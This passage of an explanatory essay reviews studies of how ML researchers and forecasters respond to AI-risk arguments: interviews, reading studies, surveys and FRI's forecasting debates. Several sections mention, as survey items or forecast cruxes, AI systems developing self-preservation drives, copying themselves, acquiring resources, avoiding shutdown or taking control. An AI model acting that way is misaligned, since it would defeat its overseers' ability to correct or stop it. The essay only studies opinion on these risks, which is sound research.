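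Gates contacted the interviewees again five to six months later, and 51 per cent reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, while 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. Because 95 per cent replied, these figures don't just reflect the people who had enjoyed the conversation. The follow-up also came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so excitement about it cannot explain the answers.

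These are still self-reports, and a researcher who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs might have come away with a clearer idea of why the argument fails, rather than agreeing with it. The study also had no control group of researchers who spent the same time discussing another question about AI. The interviews are good evidence that a long private conversation can engage AI researchers, but weaker evidence that it persuades them.

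### Which introductions researchers preferred

Later in 2022 Gates and Collin Burns tried written and recorded introductions instead. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes their pilot study, in which about 28 randomly selected authors of machine-learning papers went through eight pieces totalling around three and a half hours. They rated each piece from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

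A blog series by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, arguing that AI systems can change qualitatively as they grow, ranked first on all three scales, with an average liking score of 5.7. Gates's own talk about the interviews ranked second for liking, at 5.4. Pieces by three well-known AI researchers, Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Stuart Russell, came next overall, followed by Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern methods came seventh, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last.

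The gap between the top two pieces may be due to chance. A commenter under the post calculated that a difference at least this large would occur about 29 per cent of the time if the two pieces were equally well liked. The calculation treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, but the same people rated both pieces, so comparing each reader's two ratings would be a more sensitive test.

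The lowest-ranked pieces, by Cotra and Carlsmith, made the most direct case for existential risk. Gates and Burns remark that these two pieces and Christiano's are popular among effective altruists, whose movement overlaps heavily with the alignment community. In written comments, some researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fears. Many wanted to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence.

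One explanation is that the direct pieces claimed more. The claim that AI systems may behave in surprising ways is easier to accept than the claim that they may take power from humanity. Another commenter pointed out that some of the better-liked pieces were less forceful about existential risk. If this explains the ranking, the researchers objected to the conclusion, and better writing would not help much.

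Who wrote each piece may also have affected readers' responses, since they could see the author's name. Gates's talk is a partial counterexample, because Gates is not an AI researcher and the talk dealt with alignment at length. But the talk was about what AI researchers think, and the participants knew that Gates was helping to run the study. A researcher could separate the author's influence from the text's by showing the same text under different names.

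Everyone also received the pieces in the same order. Carlsmith and Cotra came straight after Steinhardt and may have seemed worse by comparison. Fatigue is a less likely cause, because Gates's talk came second to last and did well.

Readers found Cotra's essay about as informative as Russell's but agreed with it less. They may have learned what the alignment community believes and rejected it. The study did not measure whether any piece changed readers' estimates of the danger, so a text they disliked could have changed those estimates more than one they liked. Another commenter objected that choosing better introductions assumes the arguments are correct and need only better framing. Testing that assumption would require asking the researchers what they believe and why.

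### Tools, agents and four short readings

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or experience in machine learning. Most of the 1,090 people invited by email had published papers at NeurIPS. Field also invited doctoral students, some personal contacts and safety researchers from the fellowship programme that supported the study. To choose the questions, Field used a language model to help extract objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned the top nine into statements for participants to rate.

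The answers formed two clusters. In the "tool" cluster, people who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the "agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These are average levels of agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

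| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
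| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers differ most from the others on the off switch and on whether the risks are overstated. They differ much less on self-preservation drives, the statement closest to instrumental convergence. Many academics and engineers seem to accept that such drives could appear but expect people to stay in control anyway. Many of Gates's interviewees said the same in 2022.

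The safety researchers' column probably represents only seven people, because every average in it, including those for the two statements left out here, matches a rounded average of seven whole-number ratings. The averages are reliable evidence that these seven differ from their colleagues, but a poor estimate of what safety researchers in general think.

The clusters are also less distinct than their labels make them sound. Of the participants, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. These shares add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent of participants agreed with both statements, even though the statements belong to opposite clusters. The two views are compatible, because a person can think that a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe deserves attention and that people who talk about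 90 per cent are exaggerating.

Halfway through the survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. One was Russell's summary of the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong objective. Another was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The third was Bill Joy's well-known warning about technology, most of which isn't about AI. The fourth, the control, was a magazine article about preventing malicious use of AI. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not significantly. Readers rated Russell's text the most convincing.

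Field suggests that the two outlooks are robust and that people may become defensive when someone challenges them. The test was too small to give either claim much support. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading if they were evenly divided. By the formula in the previous section, comparing the final answers of two groups of this size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Five minutes of reading would rarely move an expert that far. Comparing how much each person's answer changed would help, but probably not enough to detect a shift of a tenth of a point.

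Some participants gave reasons for resisting the texts. One complained that the reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to extrapolating from a trend, and one of them noted that Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip) would eventually require impossibly small transistors. Whether or not these objections are good, they address the reasoning, so defensiveness is not the only explanation for why people did not change their minds.

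### Does ignorance explain scepticism?

Many in the alignment community suspect that researchers who dismiss the arguments do not know them. Field's data seem to support this, since participants who were less familiar with terms from the alignment literature were less worried. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

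The figure most likely to be quoted from this study is wrong. According to the abstract, only 21 per cent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21 per cent is the share who knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. So at least 37 per cent had heard of the term, plus however many of the 63 per cent had only heard of it.

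The relationship between familiarity and concern is also weak, although Field describes it as strong in the conclusion. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. A straight-line relationship with familiarity therefore accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in scepticism (the square of the correlation), and the rest comes from elsewhere, including noise in the answers. With 111 people, the margin of error is also wide, and the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.05 to −0.40.

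Even this weak correlation may owe a lot to the safety researchers. They know the vocabulary because it belongs to their job, and most of them probably chose the job because they were already worried. Suppose that seven of 76 participants are safety researchers, as the averages suggest if we leave out people with other jobs. They scored 1.76 points lower than the others on whether the risks are overstated. Suppose also that their familiarity was two points higher on Field's five-point scale, and that the standard deviations were 1.4 for familiarity and 1.19 for the belief. If familiarity made no difference at all within either group, the gap between the groups would still produce a correlation of

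(7/76) × (69/76) × 2 × (−1.76) ÷ (1.4 × 1.19) ≈ −0.18.

This accounts for most of the −0.23 correlation. The two-point gap and the 1.4 are guesses, so the calculation shows only that a handful of specialists could be responsible for the result. Recalculating the correlation without them would show whether they are.

Another of Field's comparisons is a little more reliable. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent, or about four of roughly 26, agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average rating of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have chosen a 4 or a 5. If all seven were in the familiar group, about four of the remaining 19 agreed, or roughly one in five. That is still well below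 41 per cent, but with only 19 people the difference could be due to chance.

Even if the correlation is real and isn't just due to the safety researchers, the causation could run the other way, because people read about subjects that worry them. A researcher who finds the idea of runaway AI silly after one conversation will probably never learn the term "instrumental convergence", so their scepticism may explain their ignorance. Field also found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning, which a sceptic could take as evidence that concern comes from not knowing enough about how AI works. Believers who reject that inference should be equally careful about inferring that scepticism comes from not knowing enough about AI safety.

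Researchers can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. Most of Field's participants were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Some who didn't know the term had evidently come across the idea in other words or worked it out for themselves.

A better test of the ignorance hypothesis is to tell people the arguments and ask whether they still disagree. Gates did this in 2022, and the interviewees who responded to the two arguments were still split after hearing them. Readers in the pilot study went through hours of material and gave their lowest agreement ratings to the pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith. None of the ten self-described experts at Kestin and Soares's Harvard event raised their estimate. Each study is small, but together they make it unlikely that ignorance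 is the main reason informed researchers remain unconvinced.

A weaker version of the hypothesis is still plausible. One-sentence summaries of an argument leave out most of its support, and some of Gates's interviewees did revise their views after thinking about the matter for the first time. Ignorance probably explains why many researchers had no settled opinion, but it explains much less about those who understood the case and expected testing and oversight to be enough. To measure how much knowledge matters, a study could recruit a few hundred researchers and give a random half of them several hours of teaching on the arguments and the main objections.

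### What researchers believe now

Gates's interviews and the readings study both predate ChatGPT, so they mainly show how researchers responded when advanced AI still seemed remote to many of them. Over a longer period, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. These surveys mostly measure what researchers believe rather than how they respond to an argument, but they show how much disagreement remains.

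In the earliest of these surveys, conducted in 2016 and described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers rated the chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The argument is that machines that can do research will speed up their own improvement. Half of the respondents put the chance at 40 per cent or lower, and 29 per cent put it above 60 per cent. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction.

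AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people invited by mistake. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives a detailed account of the survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

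The median doubled from 5 per cent a year earlier. The mean rose much less, from the 16.2 per cent that Kestin and Soares cite for 2023. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and when many answers are exactly 5 or 10, a small shift in the middle of the group can move the median from one to the other. The rise is probably real but smaller than a doubling suggests.

Researchers also disagree widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the answers in the 2024 survey were at or below 1 per cent and a quarter were at or above 25 per cent. He takes this as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything. But most respondents rejected both the view that the danger is negligible and MIRI's view that it is close to certain. The median researcher's answer is not far from the one in eight that a listener in section one reached by giving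 each premise of the central argument a probability of 0.5.

The median researcher's estimate does not measure belief in the central argument, because the survey question covered any route to extinction or disempowerment, including human misuse of AI. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked about particular scenarios over the next thirty years, 83 per cent of respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, and about 70 per cent said the same of dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46 per cent said it of powerful AI with badly set goals. A researcher can assign a 10 per cent chance to catastrophe while thinking that misalignment is one of the less likely causes.

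Critics have questioned whether the surveys create some of the worry they measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking researchers directly for the probability of extinction. In its *FAQ* on the surveys' methods, AI Impacts replies that in 2023 it worded its questions about such outcomes in four different ways, and that the median answer was 5 per cent for three wordings and 10 per cent for the fourth. That shows the answer doesn't depend on one choice of words. But all four questions raised the possibility of something like extinction, so the results cannot show how much researchers worry when nobody brings it up.

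Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The two results are compatible, because someone can think that catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about harms they consider certain. But the comparison suggests that many researchers are not strongly committed to their estimates of the risk, which they gave in answer to someone else's question.

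The people who do not reply are a larger problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that dropping out barely affected the 2023 results, because 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. That figure leaves out the much larger number who never started. If worried researchers are more likely to open an invitation to a survey about the future of AI, the published median is too high, but if they are tired of the subject, it may be too low. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

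Support for safety research is broader than belief in catastrophe. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 47 per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety more priority. The figure was 68 per cent in a similar survey described in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 72 per cent wanted more safety research. But the 2021 paper defined safety to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which an engineer could support without accepting any part of the alignment argument. The 2024 survey also found that 34 per cent of respondents preferred faster AI progress than at present and 34 per cent preferred slower.

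More recent polls are harder to compare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 AI experts, a broader group than AI researchers, judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to produce a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted a loss of 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, so these figures do not measure existential risk. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and the Romanian news site Playtech reports the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that an AI that could improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Most still thought the major risks lay in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. The poll is small and a publisher ran it, so its results deserve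 little weight on their own.

It does fit with a decline in one of the objections from 2022, that AGI will never arrive. Over a fifth of Gates's interviewees held this view, while only 3.9 per cent of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI impossible and 22.3 per cent thought it already existed. The samples and definitions differ, but AI Impacts found a shift in the same direction. According to Portfolio, its respondents in the 2022 survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059, and those in the 2024 survey gave them the same chance by 2042. Far fewer researchers can now dismiss the alignment argument on the ground that AGI will never exist. Researchers who drop that objection can still hold the ones that rely on testing, oversight and sensible design, because those do not depend on AGI being remote.

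None of this shows what changed any particular researcher's mind. AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published papers to each survey, so part of the shift may come from new people entering the field with different views. Learning which arguments, if any, change informed people's minds requires following the same people while they argue with someone who disagrees.

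## What happened when forecasters and worried experts debated for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, has run two projects in which informed people debated AI risk for weeks. The first, in 2022, was a four-month tournament for experts and skilled forecasters. For the second, in 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and asked them to work out why. At the end of both projects, the two sides still disagreed widely.

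### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The other 80 were experts on particular dangers or on long-run risks in general, and 32 of them specialised in AI. The participants estimated the chances of many events happening, some within a few years and others by 2100.

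Forecasting tournaments usually reward only accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, this tournament also gave participants an incentive to write persuasive reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. That is better than a prize for persuasion alone, which a fluent writer with a bad argument could win. But the incentive works properly only for questions that will be answered soon, and nobody will know before 2100 whether a paragraph about extinction made its readers' forecasts more accurate.

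Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, notes that "extinction" included any fall in the population below 5,000, so an outcome with a few survivors in bunkers would still have counted. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for the other threats, such as nuclear war, which suggests that part of the gap arose because the experts were more pessimistic in general, but the gap was much wider for AI.

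Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and that this was easier on distant questions, where no result would arrive in time to prove them wrong. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were. This evidence is about the believers, so it doesn't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their views either. Neither group had a clearly better record to appeal to, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found them about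 equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions.

Some readers thought the tournament had not given the arguments a fair chance. Astral Codex Ten suggested that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI extinction risk before, and that even a smart person could not absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant recalled that people posted fewer comments as the months went on. Others complained that few of the experts knew much about machine learning. FRI designed its next study partly to test these objections.

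### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

An adversarial collaboration is a study that people who disagree design together to find out what would settle their disagreement. FRI ran one from 1 April to 31 May 2023, with eleven sceptics and eleven participants it called "concerned". *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis*.

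The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, all came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1 per cent and explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people who would put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10 per cent. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

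This recruitment limits what the study can show. The concerned participants came largely from one network, so they may have shared favourite arguments and blind spots. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament where other people tried to change their minds, and anyone whose forecast had risen above 1 per cent would not have qualified. That cutoff probably excluded few superforecasters, since their median was well below 1 per cent, but the sceptics FRI recruited had already resisted one round of persuasion.

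The sceptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Holden Karnofsky, then a leading figure at Open Philanthropy, and other material the foundation's staff recommended. Participants from both groups then debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle their disagreement. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in when the forum became combative. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

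The median sceptic put in 80 hours of work and the median concerned participant 31. Because the sceptics did most of the reading and questioning, the study is a better test of how well the alignment community's arguments persuade outsiders than of how well the sceptics' arguments persuade concerned participants. If the concerned participants failed to move towards the sceptics, that could be because they spent less time on the study.

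The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which FRI defined more narrowly than most of the alignment community would. Humanity had to go extinct or suffer a collapse that kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems took permanent control but left billions of people alive would not count. The conclusion of the central alignment argument is that AI systems will mainly control the future, so a participant could accept the whole argument and still assign a low probability to catastrophe as FRI defined it.

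### How far the forecasts moved

These are the two groups' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, in per cent:

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10 | 0.12 | 25 | 20 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.46 | 28.4 | 23.8 |
| Lowest | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Highest | 3 | 2 | 65 | 55 |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. But percentage points are a poor measure of disagreement when one side's estimate is close to zero. If the sceptics had raised their estimate tenfold, the gap would have shrunk by only about one point.

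Odds treat the two sides more equally. The odds of an event are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't. At the start, the concerned group's median odds were 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 1 to 3, and the sceptics' were 0.001 ÷ 0.999, or 1 to 999. The concerned group's odds were therefore 333 times as high. At the end the ratio was

(0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.0012 ÷ 0.9988) ≈ 208.

A person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 208 to move from the sceptics' final median to the concerned group's. An observation that is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't doubles the odds, so the move would take nearly eight independent observations of that strength.

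Even the small movement that occurred had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. If each of the six had been equally likely to move either way, all six would have moved down only about once in 64 tries. But GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six told FRI that they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were starting to react. Only one clearly described learning something about the argument itself, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Of the remaining two, one had shifted some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, and the other gave no reason.

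The sceptics did not move in any consistent direction. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their mean fell, while their median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. With eleven people, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so this small rise does not show that the group became more worried. The study also had no control group of similar people who followed the news for the same two months without debating anyone.

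The narrow definition of catastrophe explains some of the disagreement. FRI also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave 1 per cent and the median concerned participant 32 per cent, an odds ratio of about 47. That is much smaller than the 208 under the narrow definition but still very large, so most of the dispute was not about whether a few people in remote places would survive.

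### Whether the two sides understood each other

FRI considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that participants had not engaged enough with each other or did not understand each other's arguments. At the end of the study, FRI asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's account of its own position with the other group's account of it.

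Each side could state the other's arguments. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples, and that people would probably solve the problem of control. The concerned participants listed all of these when asked to speak for the sceptics. The sceptics, in turn, correctly reported that the concerned group relied on the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and the pressure on companies to be careless.

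The sceptics' version of the concerned participants' case was not a perfect match. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study pointed out that the sceptics had left out one argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to *survive*, so the optimist has to defend a long list of conditions. The omission may not mean much, because the report supports that argument with a remark by only one concerned participant. The sceptics also credited the other side with arguing that people should prepare for extreme dangers even if they are unlikely, which the concerned participants themselves emphasised much less.

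Rosenberg and colleagues consider the evidence moderate, which seems right. People can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. In a stricter test, independent judges would try to distinguish the sceptics' summaries of the concerned position from those written by its supporters, without knowing who wrote which.

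Still, the results rule out the simplest version of the complaint about the tournament. These sceptics had read the community's recommended texts, questioned its experts and debated its members for two months. If 80 hours is too little time to understand the case for AI risk, very few of the people who accept it can have understood it when they first became worried.

### How to score a crux

The two groups might also have had different expectations about the next few years. Suppose they agreed that a certain result in 2028 would signal great danger, but only one group expected it. Their disagreement about 2100 would then largely be a disagreement about 2028, which they could resolve by waiting.

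To test this, FRI had participants look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the main dispute. FRI wanted cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

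FRI's score for a single person is the "value of information", which measures how much learning the answer would change that person's belief, in expectation. "In expectation" means that each possible change counts in proportion to its probability, so a shocking event that almost nobody expects scores low. In an example from the report, a concerned participant currently puts the risk at 25 per cent and thinks a hopeful development has a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the estimate will fall to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7 per cent. These two figures average out to the present estimate:

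0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

If a person is consistent, their current estimate must equal the average estimate they expect to hold after hearing the answer to a question. Someone who expected that average to be 20 per cent would have no reason to be at 25 per cent now.

Rosenberg and colleagues compare each score with the value of asking an oracle whether AI will cause the catastrophe. For at least half the people in each group, they found a question worth at least 5 to 10 per cent as much as the oracle's answer. The example is a crux of roughly this strength, and its answer would remove about 5 per cent of the participant's uncertainty, measured by entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. That is a small reduction, but it is hard to learn much about the rest of the century from one question about 2030.

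A question can be informative for both sides without bringing them together, so FRI also scored questions by their "value of discrimination", which is how much the answer is expected to change the disagreement between two people. One of the best questions by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, FRI expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5 per cent.

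Why so little? A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the main reason. Suppose that two people are considering whether testers will find these abilities:

| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| Chance that testers find the abilities | 50% | 30% | |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they do | 31% | 2.4% | 28.6 |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they don't | 19% | 0.4% | 18.6 |

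If we take a middle estimate and give the finding a 40 per cent chance, the expected gap is 0.4 × 28.6 + 0.6 × 18.6 = 22.6 points, about 6 per cent smaller than 24.

This reduction comes entirely from the two people's disagreement about how likely the finding is. If both had given it a 40 per cent chance, each person's possible future estimates would average out to their present one, and the expected gap would still be 24 (provided the concerned person stays the more worried of the two whatever happens). So a question can close much of the gap only if the two sides expect quite different answers and would also change their minds a good deal. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction, which left little room for such questions.

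The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently think they have more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it above 1 per cent. If they did, their average future estimate would be above 0.1 per cent, and they should raise their present estimate to match.

The invented example also shows a weakness in measuring disagreement in percentage points. If the testers find the abilities, the gap widens from 24 points to 28.6, which looks like divergence, but the sceptic's estimate more than doubles and the ratio between the two people's odds falls from 33 to 18. If the testers find nothing, the gap narrows but the ratio rises to 58. Whether an alarming result would bring the two sides together therefore depends partly on how one measures the distance between them.

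Several other things may have kept the scores low. Participants may have failed to think of better questions. FRI scored each question separately and did not ask how people's views would change if several surprising things happened at once, which could move them much further than any single event. People may also interpret the same result differently. If an AI resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might assume it had met the wording of the question in some harmless way.

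### What would change each side's mind

The two groups' best cruxes were mostly different. The concerned participants' best cruxes tended to be about alignment and alignment research. The sceptics would learn more from the development of lethal technologies and from demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI capability were weak cruxes, though they are common topics in public debate about AI.

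The question about METR mattered to both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive but would change their estimates if real systems behaved as the theory predicts. The concerned participants would become less worried if years passed without anyone finding such abilities. This is one of the study's more useful results, because it shows that the sceptics were willing to consider the possibility but wanted a different kind of evidence than they were being offered.

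Another highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The report favors a charitable explanation, that when people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, it suggests they have learned something important. A less charitable explanation is that people follow their friends. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true of the same person.

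### The next thousand years

The third explanation FRI considered was that the groups had different expectations about the more distant future. Both groups, however, thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, which many outsiders would dispute. The median sceptic gave this a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent. Unlike many of the AI researchers whom Gates interviewed in 2022, these sceptics did not rely on the idea that powerful AI would never arrive.

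The two groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards. FRI asked when, if ever, AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

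At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, whether deliberate, accidental or through human misuse; the loss of half the human population because of misaligned AI; and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The median concerned participant gave a 40 per cent chance of at least one of these happening, and the median sceptic gave 30 per cent. The two medians differ by a factor of about 1.6 in odds, compared with 208 on the original question.

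The two groups came closest to agreement here, but not because anyone changed their mind. FRI had asked a different question that changed both the period and the list of harms, so the figures don't show which change mattered more. Some of the added harms have little to do with alignment, since people could use perfectly obedient AI systems to make each other miserable.

Timing seems to matter a great deal. The concerned participants expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the thousand years. If the sceptics' 30 per cent came from a constant yearly risk, about 2.7 percentage points of it would fall before 2100. That is more than twenty times their median for existential catastrophe in the same period, but the two answers are compatible because the 30 per cent covers a much longer list of harms.

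Thousand-year forecasts deserve little trust as predictions, and several participants said so. One described a forecast as a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate". The forecasts are more informative as a record of attitudes. A sceptic who gives AI a 30 per cent chance of eventually doing terrible harm does not think the whole subject is science fiction. Many of the sceptics considered even their estimates for this century worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

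### A difference in outlook

FRI's last explanation for the disagreement was that the two groups may reason differently about the future in general. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans appeared. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

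Each group could point to history, but they chose different parts of it. Someone who starts with how often humanity has gone extinct will get a very low initial probability, while starting with how less intelligent species such as mammoths have fared gives a high one. Further discussion of AI may not help much with this choice, because the groups already agree on the historical facts.

The evidence for this explanation is the weakest of the four, since it comes mainly from what participants wrote while arguing about AI. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary objected that trust in multi-step arguments is a worldview only if the concerned participants apply it to other questions too. If they make an exception for AI, it may be special pleading. Another reader suggested that the concerned group had to argue this way, because anyone who predicts a break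 with the past needs theory to explain why the past is a bad guide, whereas a sceptic can point to the record. If this is right, the two groups might swap styles of argument on a subject where history favoured the other side. FRI lists this as an open question, and a similar study of a different dispute could help answer it.

The sceptics also spent longer on each question than the worried group, met more of their deadlines and answered more emails, which led FRI to wonder whether they were more conscientious by temperament. But most of them were superforecasters, who had earned that status by doing this kind of work carefully, so their habits may have more to do with how people become superforecasters than with why people doubt that AI is dangerous.

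### How often adversarial collaborations change minds

Adversarial collaborations do not usually produce agreement, which makes a stalemate after eight weeks less surprising. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in the social sciences. (Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, also worked on both of FRI's studies.) About 34 per cent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported that nobody had, and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One such answer was that the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds.

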